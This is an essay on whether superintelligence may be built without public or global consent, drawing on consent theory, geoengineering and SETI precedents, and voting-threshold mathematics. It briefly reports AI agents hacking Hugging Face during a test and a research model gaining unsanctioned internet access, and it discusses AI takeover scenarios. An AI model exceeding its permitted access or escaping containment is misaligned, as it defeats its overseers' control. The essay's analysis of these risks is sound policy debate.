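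Many more leaders asked for limits at the United Nations that September. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre responded with a list of laws for every country to pass at once, including licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement. The list did not include public agreement. Aguirre had organized the call for that condition and may not have given it up, since these were emergency measures, but he was no longer pressing for it when governments were listening.

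The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would go further than the statement by forbidding superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Its definition of superintelligence covers systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes some models already on sale. Experts would advise the agency, but the bill's summary includes no role for the public in lifting the ban or the pause. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

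### What the companies agreed to

In 2026 the companies themselves began to ask for a slower pace. In January Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. In June Anthropic asked for the option to slow or pause development so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up (Quartz, 2026). Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. By then Anthropic's own model was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software.

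In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing down in case that became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei called for slower frontier AI development on 12 September, in an essay titled "We must pace the frontier". His reason, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, was that models were improving faster than safeguards and governance could handle. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined the call,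 and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant somewhat less growth, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

Better governance might include asking the public, but none of these announcements made public agreement a condition. When Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council eleven days later, they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Governments and companies could do all of this without finding out whether the public wanted superintelligence.

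Recent accidents are a more likely reason for executives to say such things in public than the 2025 statement, though the statement may have made it easier. That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. In the germline debate, too, births and damaged chromosomes apparently changed more minds than the summit's wording did.

No government or leading AI company has publicly accepted that superintelligence should be built only if the public agrees. No law sets this condition, and no institution is responsible for judging whether the public agrees, although several groups have proposed or held citizens' assemblies on AI. Campaigners are also divided. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* keeps the condition, but Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a 2026 pledge promoted by popular video creators, calls only for a global slowdown through international agreements.

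OpenAI paused some of its work for safety reasons twice in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and its frontier training now runs without live internet access. These pauses show that a leading laboratory can stop some work for days or weeks while competitors carry on. But OpenAI could resume once it had corrected a fault in its own containment, whereas a pause for lack of public agreement would have to last until people outside the company had decided.

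## Whose consent would count, and whether a majority can give it for everyone

An AI company might need the agreement of its own country's citizens, everyone alive, or a larger group that includes people not yet born. Which group is right depends on why people outside the company should have a say at all. The philosopher Kelly Smith gave one reason in a debate about whether astronomers should send messages to extraterrestrials. In an abstract for a workshop run by METI International (2017), a nonprofit that wants to send such messages, Smith assumes for the sake of argument that the danger is extremely small. But the worst outcome would be the end of all life on Earth, and no scientific finding can settle how much risk of that is reasonable. Smith thinks scientists have no more right to settle it for humanity than doctors have to decide which risks their patients will take, and that only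 "something like the informed consent of humanity" could justify sending a message.

The same argument applies to a species-level AI transition:

1. Nobody may impose a grave and irreversible risk on other people without their consent, or a legitimate authorization in its place.
2. The transition would impose such a risk on everyone.
3. Nobody has obtained either kind of permission.
4. So the transition may not go ahead.

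People who accept this argument can still want superintelligence, because the prohibition ends once somebody obtains permission.

### Which risks need permission

Almost everything people do puts somebody else at risk. A driver going out for milk might hit a pedestrian, and a government that builds a road knows that people will die on it. If every risk needed the consent of everyone exposed to it, people could do almost nothing. Robert Nozick, one of the strictest modern defenders of individual rights, accepted this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and would have let people take many risks with others if they paid for any harm. But nobody can compensate people for their extinction, or for permanently losing the power to govern themselves. Drivers also have a kind of authorization, because they follow traffic laws that a legislature made and can tighten.

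Inventors usually need nobody's permission, and most of us are better off for it. Being affected by a choice does not by itself give a person a say in it. Nozick gives the example of four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but they have no right to vote on it. The example does not cover a technology that threatens people's lives or their share in governing themselves, because people have a right to both, while none of the suitors had a right to marry her. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* compares AI companies to a neighbor who experiments with explosive chemicals in an apartment building. The freedom to do chemistry would not excuse the neighbor, but the comparison works only if superintelligence is comparably dangerous, so a developer who claims a liberty to invent still has to argue about the risk.

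Refusing permission can also harm people. At the same workshop, Alan Penny of the University of St Andrews argued that aliens might destroy us or save us from destroying ourselves. He thought nobody could estimate either chance, so there was no rational way to choose between sending a message and staying silent. Similarly, a superintelligence might cure diseases that will otherwise kill people now alive.

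In common morality, failing to save people is less serious than endangering them, which is why a surgeon may not take a healthy person's organs to save five patients. Some philosophers reject that distinction, but the consent argument does not depend on it. The people who would die without a cure are among those whose permission the developer needs, and they can give it. They have a reason to agree because they could die waiting, but that does not entitle the developer to agree for them.

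### How grave and how permanent

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty to ban superintelligence, note that many people put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. Nobody can measure this probability, and it may be far lower. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and no government would let a private company take that risk with any other product.

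The harm might also be permanent. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that climate change moves slowly enough to allow some trial and error, whereas people who lost control of a digital intelligence might never regain it.

Developers can reply that critics have not proved any of this. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the burden of proof is on the people who want to build general intelligence to show that the risks are manageable. The paper's reason, that general intelligence may not help a species survive in the long run, is speculative. A better reason is that we already require drug makers to show that a drug is safe enough before they sell it, even though a bad drug harms only the people who take it.

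Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, argue that an AGI that did exactly what people asked could still end democracy. If it were better than most humans at all cognitive tasks, it would probably also be better at designing and enforcing rules. Clubs, schools and government agencies would have good reason to let it govern, and people would then be tempted to let it choose their priorities as well. Lazar and Pascal doubt that human overseers would prevent this, because decades of automation research show that people supervising automated systems tend to fail at critical moments.

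Giving up self-government to AI has been called a walk down a primrose path, but some people want it. A handover that went to plan would certainly end self-government, and whether that would be a harm depends on what people want. Outsiders can't know that without asking them.

### Has anyone already agreed?

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its release, but using AI doesn't establish consent to it if people have no practical way to refuse. John Locke treated use as a form of consent to government in his *Second Treatise* (1689), where he held that anyone who so much as travels freely on a country's highways tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

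Hume's reply applies even more strongly to superintelligence, because nobody can leave the planet. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has accepted only the chatbot. She may know nothing of the company's larger plans, or may use the product only because her employer expects it, and she has not agreed to anything on behalf of people who never use it. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* goes too far the other way in objecting that the companies never asked the public whether it wanted chatbots. Few companies ask before launching a product, and whether they should depends on the stakes.

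Another objection is that the public does not understand AI well enough to decide. Patients don't understand pharmacology either, but they can weigh the main risks and alternatives once a doctor has explained them. If nobody can explain superintelligence that well, informed consent is impossible for now, and the builders would have to wait. Even if experts know more than everyone else, they still need someone to put them in charge. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy".

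Much of the question isn't technical. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) shows that even definitions of AGI contain choices about what matters. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which ranks paid work above other kinds. The paper argues that which machines are worth building is a political question, and that if only large corporations promote a vision of AGI, the values that prevail will reflect "power divorced from legitimacy".

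If the public has not consented, somebody may still have authorized the companies on its behalf. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) sets three conditions for the proper use of power over others: it must serve justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and be held by people with the authority to use it. He was writing about online platforms and similar systems, but the conditions are general. An AI company could have excellent aims and careful internal rules and still not meet them because it lacks authority.

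Lazar and Pascal find that it does fail, because a few people at very few companies are choosing to pursue AGI, and no board of directors can represent everyone whose life AGI would change. They want democracies to decide whether to build AGI at all, a decision they call a "greenlight". Most public debate has been about guardrails instead. Some companies invite the public to contribute, but they still set the agenda and decide where contributions are welcome. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's experiment with principles written by the public. The experiment showed that such participation is technically feasible, and the public's principles put more weight on objectivity and accessibility than the company's own. But doing this work openly and seriously does not give a company democratic authority.

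*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes moving that authority from companies to the political community, which would adopt a model's rules in public, publish its reasons, and renew or amend the rules by public procedures. This would give the public real power over how an AI behaves, but it would not settle whether anyone should build a superintelligence unless the community could also forbid building one.

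Government involvement so far is not authorization. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that officials and executives negotiated the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House without public deliberation or a vote in Congress. The companies revise their safety policies on their own, and people affected by a new model have no way to contest its release.

The absence of a ban does not amount to permission, even though elected governments know what the AI companies are doing and let them continue. That tolerance is the best argument that the companies have authorization, and *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, even calls the US government the industry's chief enabler under both Biden and Trump. But when Britain allowed mitochondrial donation, Parliament voted on that particular change, and no legislature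 has voted on superintelligence in this way. If the US Congress did, it would speak only for Americans, and no other existing body could decide for everyone either. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that frontier AI has no single center of control, because laboratories, defense agencies, investors and the organizations that deploy the models each control only part of it.

### Why everyone cannot consent

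One could require the actual consent of every person. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an imagined society with roughly that rule, where a strong taboo forbids autonomous AGI from doing anything that affects people who have not agreed to it in advance. AGI systems may suggest actions for a human to approve and take responsibility for, or act alone in closed settings that affect nobody else. They may not operate a robot in the street or post on social media without supervision.

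The rule makes sense for a robot, which can keep away from people who object, but it would forbid any handover of government, because an AI cannot govern only the people who agreed. Small children and people with advanced dementia cannot consent. More than 100 million babies are born each year, so even a perfectly organized poll of humanity would be out of date before it ended. A single refusal would also block the transition for everyone else. Anyone who thinks the transition could be permissible must therefore accept some substitute for individual consent.

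### What a majority can give

Locke proposed the best-known substitute. He thought people are naturally free and that nobody can become subject to political power without consenting. But he argued that once people have agreed to form one community, the majority may decide for all of them. If only unanimous decisions counted, illness, business and differences of opinion would stop the community from ever acting.

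In Locke's theory, a majority's right to decide for everyone comes from an earlier agreement by everyone to decide together. Humanity has never made such an agreement, so a worldwide majority in favor of superintelligence would be strong evidence of public opinion but, on Locke's terms, would not bind the minority. A national majority does bind its own minority, if we accept some account of how citizens have joined the state, but it does not bind foreigners.

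Locke also limited what a majority could do. He held that people cannot consent to become slaves, because they do not have full power over their own lives and so cannot give it away. This depends on his belief that people belong to God, which many readers now reject. But he also argued that a legislature cannot transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people only lent it that power, and this argument does not depend on theology. Under that argument, a legislature could use an AI as an adviser or as an agent it can dismiss, but could not make it a permanent sovereign.

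John Rawls based legitimacy on what people could accept rather than on what they have agreed to. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that political power is used properly when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. A majority may pass ordinary laws under such a constitution, and those laws bind the people who voted against them.

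A permanent handover would probably fail this test, because the right to take part in politics is one of the essentials and an AI that made every major decision would leave nothing to take part in. Dan Faggella argues that AI could carry the flame of consciousness further than humans can. That argument would also fail the test, because reasonable people with different religions and philosophies cannot all be expected to accept a theory of cosmic value as the basis of their government. A powerful AI that stayed under the control of elected institutions might pass.

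The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, and he was right that people are not bound by a deal just because they would have accepted it. Rawls's principle is therefore more useful for ruling out forms of AI rule than for authorizing them. If some people could not reasonably accept a form of AI rule, a majority should not impose it on them, but even if everyone could accept it, someone still has to ask them. Rawls also wrote the principle for a single democratic society, so it does not show who could decide for several.

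Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) argues that someone can have authority over a person who refuses to accept it, if the refusal is wrong. Estlund calls this "normative consent". In his example, a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded after a plane crash, and he refuses to take orders from her. Estlund thinks she has authority over him anyway, because it would be wrong for him not to accept it. This idea may appeal to AI developers, who could argue that if superintelligence would save millions of lives, it is wrong to refuse it, and so refusals do not count.

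But the passenger already has a duty to help injured people, the attendant is plainly suited to take charge, and her authority will end when the rescuers arrive. Nobody has shown that people have a duty to let a machine govern them, nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be fit to do it, and the handover would be permanent. Normative consent might justify giving an AI limited powers for a few weeks in a pandemic, but Estlund himself holds that power over people needs a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view, and permanent rule by an AI has no such justification at present.

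A majority can bind a minority only if the group has a right to decide together and remains able to decide again. A higher voting threshold would protect the minority better, but it could not give people the right to decide as a group if they didn't already have it.

### Everyone the decision might affect

A maxim of Roman law held that what touches all must be approved by all. The political theorist Robert Goodin developed the modern version, the all-affected principle, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argued that a group cannot vote on who should be a voter, because someone would first have to decide who belongs to the group. He proposed including everyone whose interests the decision affects.

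But we cannot know whom a decision affects until the group has made it, and the outcome may depend on who is in the group. Goodin concluded that the group must include everyone who might be affected by any option it could consider. For most decisions this would be absurd, because nearly everyone on Earth would get a vote on nearly everything. Other theorists would include only the people a decision coerces or legally binds, so a foreigner who loses business because of a new tax would have no vote on it.

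The difference between these principles hardly matters here, because superintelligence could affect everyone and a handover would put everyone under the AI's authority. A national vote would therefore leave out most of the people with a claim to a say, just as the town's referendum on the reservoir left out the village downstream.

Including them is difficult in practice. Discussing how humanity might answer an alien message, Hatfield and Trueblood point out in *SETI and Democracy* that United Nations member states differ widely in how democratic they are, so a government's vote may not represent its people. They also question whether a worldwide vote could have democratic authority without a global "demos", a people who regard themselves as making decisions together. A large enough vote could be feasible, since about 615 million people voted in India's 2019 election, but those voters already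 belonged to one political community.

A global authority would also be dangerous. Lazar warns in slides from the MINT Lab, which he leads, that centralizing power might avoid the worst risks of AGI but sacrifice liberal democracy. People who want the world to authorize superintelligence therefore have to keep the authorizing body from becoming too powerful.

### Who may speak for Earth

The astronomers' debate is older than the one about superintelligence and has led to several attempts to consult humanity. According to Hatfield and Trueblood, three people developed the plaques that NASA attached to the Pioneer spacecraft in the early 1970s, and about four wrote the radio message sent from Arecibo in 1974. Later senders involved the public. In 2008 about half a million users of the social network Bebo helped choose the content of a transmission toward the planet Gliese 581 c, and a 2016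 transmission carried 3,775 messages from around the world.

The organizers of these projects let the public help decide what the message would say, but made the decision to send one themselves. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) observed that nobody had held significant international consultations before transmitting. A project can therefore greatly increase public participation without giving anyone outside it the power to refuse. Lazar and Pascal see the same problem in the AI companies' consultations.

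In February 2015, ten months before the gene editing summit, a group that included Elon Musk and the novelist David Brin demanded a "worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" before anyone sent another message into space. The astronomer Seth Shostak answered, in The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?*, that he did not know "what the decision metric is". The signers had no better answer, and R. Alta Charo later raised the same problem about consensus on germline editing.

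Shostak also thought it was too late to hide, because advanced aliens could already detect our radio and television signals. Brin disputed this, saying the signals were too weak. If Shostak is right, a deliberate message adds little risk, so there is less need to get anyone's permission. AI developers sometimes make a similar argument, that somebody will build superintelligence anyway. But our broadcasts have already left Earth, whereas nobody has to build superintelligence, and a developer who joins the race makes it more likely that somebody will.

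The rule about replying to an extraterrestrial signal is stricter than any rule about sending the first message. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics adopted principles that forbade a reply before "appropriate international consultations", but left the consultation procedure to a later agreement. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025) describes a new draft that keeps the prohibition and involves the UN, but still leaves that procedure for future work. Garrett, Denning and colleagues had invited more than 350 people to comment on an earlier version and received 30 responses. Their committee planned to adopt the final text by a simple majority of its own members.

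The draft doesn't involve sending a message on humanity's behalf, which thirty responses could never authorize. A small group of experts can promise to hold back without anyone's permission, because holding back imposes nothing new on the rest of us. They need broader authority only to go ahead or to force others to hold back. By this standard, an AI company needs no global vote to pause its own work, but a government would need legal authority over every company to stop them all.

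Hatfield and Trueblood also commissioned a poll of 2,000 British adults in September 2019 on how humanity should decide its response to an alien message. Scientists were the most popular choice, with 39 percent, followed by elected representatives with 15 percent. A worldwide referendum and a citizens' assembly got 11 percent each, and 23 percent did not know. This counts against the assumption that people want to decide such things themselves, although respondents had to choose one method, and those who spoke to the researchers in person mostly preferred a mixture. If people do want scientists to decide, they can authorize them to do so, and the scientists would then be accountable to the public.

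The New Atlantis welcomed the fact that nobody can settle such a question for the whole planet, and answered "nobody, thank goodness" to the question of who speaks for Earth.

### The balloon over Kiruna

In 2021 one community successfully opposed a step toward a technology that could affect the whole planet. Researchers at Harvard University had designed SCoPEx, an experiment to study how particles that reflect sunlight behave in the stratosphere, because releasing large amounts of them might cool the Earth. They planned to test their balloon equipment that June from a space center near Kiruna in northern Sweden. The site lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of between 70,000 and 100,000 who live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia.

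*Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) says that the Saami Council, which represents Saami organizations in all four countries, learned of the flight that February from campaigners against geoengineering. In its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the council warned of catastrophic consequences and objected that the project had consulted neither the Saami nor Swedish society. The council wanted no such research until there was full global consensus that it was acceptable.

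The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight within weeks. Risse (2023) writes in *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change* that the Swedish government ordered the cancellation, though other accounts describe a joint decision with Harvard. In June the council sent Harvard a letter, signed by 35 Indigenous groups, asking it to end the whole project. The researchers had suspended work by August 2023, and the following March Shaw and Stock announced in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the lead scientist was no longer pursuing the experiment. Harvey (2024) writes in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment* that the project failed to hold field tests because environmentalists and Indigenous residents opposed it.

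The council had a strong claim to a say in what happened over Saami land, since the UN's 2007 declaration on Indigenous rights calls for free, prior and informed consent to such projects. But its main objection was to dimming the sun, which one equipment test would not have done. The Saami were the right people to ask about the flight as a local event, but if we treat it as the first step toward changing the whole planet's climate, they and the Harvard researchers were each a tiny part of the group with a claim.

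Each time AI developers train a more capable model, they face the same choice between describing it as a single training run and describing it as one step in a series. A single run may be harmless even if the series ends in a handover. *Dimming the midnight sun?* explains that Indigenous peoples have learned to refuse early, because once a developer has spent money on a project, "consultation" often means hearing about a decision already made. That is a good reason to ask the public about superintelligence before anyone can build it, though people asked that early will know less about what they are deciding.

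Risse thinks Harvard should have listened to the council, respectfully disagreed and held the flight somewhere else. He supports the research because the world may need to know whether this kind of cooling works, and he doesn't think a duty to hear people gives them a veto. He is right about the global question, because the people whom warming will harm most had as much at stake as the Saami, and nobody asked them whether to cancel. But moving the flight would not have answered the council's complaint that no one had authorized the project, and a developer who can always find another site never has to answer such a complaint.

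Two other experiments show how asking for consent can help and how it can go wrong. Researchers who tried to brighten clouds over the Great Barrier Reef first got consent from the organization of the area's traditional owners, who sent an observer, and the work went ahead. In Haida Gwaii, off the coast of British Columbia, one of two Haida councils approved an experiment that put iron into the ocean. Many Haida rejected it and said the council had not expressed the majority's view. The council's right to give consent was in dispute, much as a national government's would be if it approved superintelligence on behalf of humanity.

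### People who do not exist yet

Climate decisions raise a further problem, according to Risse, because only people alive now take part. They are tempted to favor themselves, and nobody from the future can object. He suggests giving more weight to Indigenous views of nature because they differ so much from the outlook that caused the climate crisis, but he adds that Indigenous people are not stand-ins for future generations. Hearing from a wider range of living people can correct some of our bias, but it cannot provide the consent of people who are not yet born.

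In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), a book about genetic engineering, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought parents could presume a child's consent to an intervention that prevents a terrible disease, since practically anyone would want to avoid the disease. But they could not presume consent to an enhancement that reflects their own tastes. He feared that an enhanced child, who could not argue with her genes as she could with her upbringing, would no longer see herself as the sole author of her life or as the equal of those who designed her.

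For AI, this would let us presume that our descendants consent to protection from plagues or asteroids, but not that they consent to being ruled by an AI, because people reasonably disagree about that. Joel Feinberg's idea of a child's "right to an open future" (1980) supports the same conclusion. Feinberg argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust, such as the right to choose a career or a religion, and must not close off those choices before the child can make them. A generation that permanently handed over its government to an AI would close off its descendants' choice of how to live together.

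Derek Parfit's non-identity problem (1984) seems to undermine this complaint. Large policies change who meets whom and when they conceive, so within a few generations the people living under an AI's rule would never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the handover has not made them worse off. The problem does not usually arise when a doctor edits an existing embryo, since the same child would probably have been born anyway.

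Gregory Kavka argued in 1982 that this does not excuse everything. He described a couple who conceive a child only because a buyer has paid them to produce a slave. The child owes his existence to the contract and may be glad to be alive, but the couple have still wronged him, because nobody should create a person in order to put him under someone else's power. Mild AI rule would wrong our descendants less than slavery wrongs Kavka's child, but even if they lived comfortably, they could object that their ancestors had no right to choose a permanent ruler for them.

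If succession ended in human extinction, there would be no descendants to object. The people wronged would be those alive at the time, and the case against succession would depend on their refusal and on whatever value we give to humanity's survival.

### AI systems as parties to the decision

The transition would also affect AI systems, if any of them can have experiences. Experts disagree about whether to take this possibility seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. One anonymous respondent warned that treating advanced systems as mere tools could normalize "a profound moral catastrophe", while another was more than 99.999 percent sure that the risk as described was nothing. No one can justify that much certainty without an accepted test for consciousness.

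Even a conscious AI should not automatically get a vote. A company can copy a model a million times, so a rule of one vote per system would give the decision to whoever owned the most chips. The company also trains the model's preferences, so an AI that voted for a handover might only be repeating what the company had taught it. We already protect children and animals without giving them a vote, and guardians independent of the companies could similarly speak for AI systems.

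AI systems that nobody has built have no claim to be created. Humanity would not wrong a future superintelligence by never creating it, even if, as a successionist may think, it would matter more than any human. This would change once such beings existed in large numbers. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* argues that people who create generally intelligent systems take on responsibilities toward them, and switching them off might then be a grave wrong. By building conscious AI, one generation could thus give later ones a moral reason not to undo its decision, even if they still could.

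## How much agreement would be enough

Even if a body had the right to decide for everyone whom superintelligence would affect, it would still need a threshold, the share of votes required to pass a proposal. Rousseau thought that the more serious a decision is, the closer the vote should come to unanimity. He suggested three quarters for legislation, two thirds for matters of state and a bare majority for elections, but only as examples (quoted in List 2003, *What is special about the proportion?*). Many people share his intuition, but it doesn't determine a specific threshold, and some theorists think it is wrong.

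### The case for a bare majority

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must always produce a result, even if it is a tie. It must treat voters alike, so that two people could swap ballots without changing the result. It must treat the options alike, so that reversing every ballot reverses the result. And if the options are tied and one voter changes her mind, the option she now prefers must win.

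Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out that a two-thirds rule treats voters alike. But the rule favors the status quo. If 60 people out of 100 vote to build superintelligence, the other 40 get their way. Anyone who proposes such a rule has to justify favoring that option, although May's theorem does not prove that doing so is wrong.

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, took the viewpoint of one committee member who does not know what proposals will come up. He assumed that she minds the committee rejecting something she supports as much as she minds it passing something she opposes, and that each member is as likely to favor a proposal as to oppose it, whatever the others think. In a committee of five, she then gets her way 11 times in 16 under majority rule. Under unanimity she gets it 17 times in 32, barely more than half the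 time, because she can block anything but can almost never get anything passed. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved generally that simple majority does best.

Both assumptions are doubtful for superintelligence. Rae himself noted that a conservative might mind unwanted change more than unwanted stability. People's preferences may also be correlated, and Schmitz and Tröger (2010) found in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* that another rule is then sometimes better for everybody than majority rule.

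### When the outvoted have more to lose

Rae's model can be extended to unequal losses. Suppose that being forced into a change is *w* times as bad for an opponent as missing it is for a supporter. A member who doesn't know which side she will be on should want the change to pass only if supporters outnumber opponents by more than *w* to one, which is a share of more than *w*/(*w* + 1). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is half. If opponents lose twice as much, it is two thirds, and if they lose nine times as much, it is nine tenths. So anyone who proposes a two-thirds threshold on these grounds is assuming that opponents have twice as much to lose.

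People seem to set voting thresholds too low. In the experiment reported in *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, participants chose a voting rule for their group before learning what they would personally gain or lose from a change. They raised the threshold when opponents were likely to lose heavily, but not by enough to protect the minority.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the best-known account of the trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in the chapter that Econlib republished as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They weighed two burdens on each member of a group. The first is the harm she suffers from decisions that others make against her wishes. It falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because she can then veto anything that would hurt her. The second is the effort of reaching agreement, which climbs steeply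 near unanimity because each member knows the others need her consent and holds out for better terms. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two.

How much agreement is enough depends on the subject. When a decision could strip people of basic rights, the expected harm stays high unless almost everyone has to agree. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, a zoning board needs near-consensus among the neighbors before it changes the permitted use of a plot. If that requirement is justified for a new building next door, it is surely justified for a decision that could end self-government, because the harm would be greater.

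Permanence strengthens this conclusion. The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity* (Econlib), argues that only the time and effort needed to reach agreement can justify accepting less than unanimity. A person can judge whether saving that effort is worthwhile because she expects a long series of decisions, and can weigh what she will gain from the votes she wins against what she will lose when she is outvoted. A permanent handover to AI would be the last decision in the series, so the people who were outvoted would have no later vote in which to make up their loss.

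Unanimity among eight billion people is impossible, however, and even unanimity among governments would require large concessions. The philosopher Brian Barry warned that groups with a veto may use it to extort privileges. A government whose consent was required could demand chips, money or territory in return, and its agreement would then be weak evidence that its people accepted superintelligence.

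When the harm is grave and agreement is too hard to reach, Buchanan and Tullock would have the group leave the matter to private choice. That is sensible for a plot of land but not for superintelligence. They also describe a rule under which any one person may act for the whole group. Under such a rule, any resident could order repairs to her own street and bill everyone for them. They expected this to do much more harm than ordinary private conduct, which property law limits. The development of superintelligence now comes close to that rule, since the first company to succeed would commit everyone to the transition.

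### Who wins if nobody agrees

Barry imagined five strangers in a railway compartment with no sign about smoking. If they need unanimity to forbid smoking, one smoker can overrule the other four, and if they need unanimity to permit it, one nonsmoker can. Requiring unanimity sounds equally fair in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether smoking is allowed when they fail to agree.

In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae (1975) concluded that a universal right of consent is logically impossible, because doing nothing is also a policy and somebody may object to it. Under a unanimity rule, he wrote, he could keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while the reader's sick child went hungry, unless he chose to give it up.

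Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many*, extends the complaint to supermajorities, thresholds above half but short of unanimity. She thinks they fail to treat citizens' judgments as equally worthy. Medieval churchmen adopted them for electing popes after giving up hope that the Holy Spirit would bring all the cardinals to one choice. Supermajorities let them decide despite a few holdouts, and people used them to restrain majorities only later. In British Columbia in 2005, 57.7 percent of voters and majorities in 77 of 79 districts supported a new electoral system, but the government had required 60 percent, so the old system survived.

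High thresholds do not reliably protect the weak either. *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, Adrian Vermeule's New Republic review of Schwartzberg's book, notes that a minority suffering under present arrangements is better off with a low threshold for changing them. People dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure are one such minority.

AI companies are building steadily more capable systems and will continue unless somebody stops them, so a high threshold for passing laws works in their favor. In the US Senate, ending debate on most bills takes three fifths of the members, so 41 senators can block a ban on superintelligence. Even the 64 percent of Americans who opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll would fall short of a two-thirds requirement. If the law already banned superintelligence, a two-thirds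 requirement for lifting the ban would favor the people who want to keep it.

*Special majorities rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2006) discusses a more even-handed rule that requires the same large majority for either option. This removes the bias but often produces no verdict. The paper suggests ways to settle undecided questions, such as letting judges extrapolate from what the voters did decide. If a vote on superintelligence deadlocked, development would continue, so even this rule would need an interim order to stop it.

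The choice of default therefore has to rest on the merits of the options, not on which one is already under way. Schwartzberg accepts a bias where there is a moral reason for it, as in criminal trials, where convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A similar reason applies here, because a mistaken approval may be impossible to correct, whereas a later vote can correct a mistaken refusal, although some people will have died in the meantime. This supports a low threshold for stopping development and a high one for letting it go ahead. Supporters of superintelligence could fairly call the arrangement lopsided. It is defensible only if the danger is real enough that a person would choose it without knowing her own future opinion.

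### A hundred voters and a million

So far the voters have wanted different things. They might instead want the same thing, such as to survive, but disagree about whether a proposed system is safe. Each vote is then evidence about whether the system is safe. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out his assumptions. There are two options, and voters judge independently and are each right more often than not. Under these assumptions, a majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right.

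List (2004), in *On the significance of the absolute margin*, uses the same model to calculate how large a majority should convince us. Suppose 100 independent voters each have a 0.6 chance of judging correctly whether the system is safe or dangerous, and the two possibilities are equally likely before the vote. If approving a dangerous system would be 1,000 times as bad as refusing a safe one, approval makes sense only when the odds that the system is safe are better than 1,000 to 1.

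A yes vote is 1.5 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous (0.6 divided by 0.4), so each yes multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each no divides them by 1.5. A yes and a no cancel out. Only the lead matters, and a lead of *m* votes gives odds of 1.5 to the power *m*. To pass 1,000, the lead must be more than

ln 1000 / ln 1.5 ≈ 17.04.

A lead of 17 gives odds of 985 to 1, which is slightly too low. With 100 voters the lead is always even, so approval needs a lead of 18, or 59 votes to 41.

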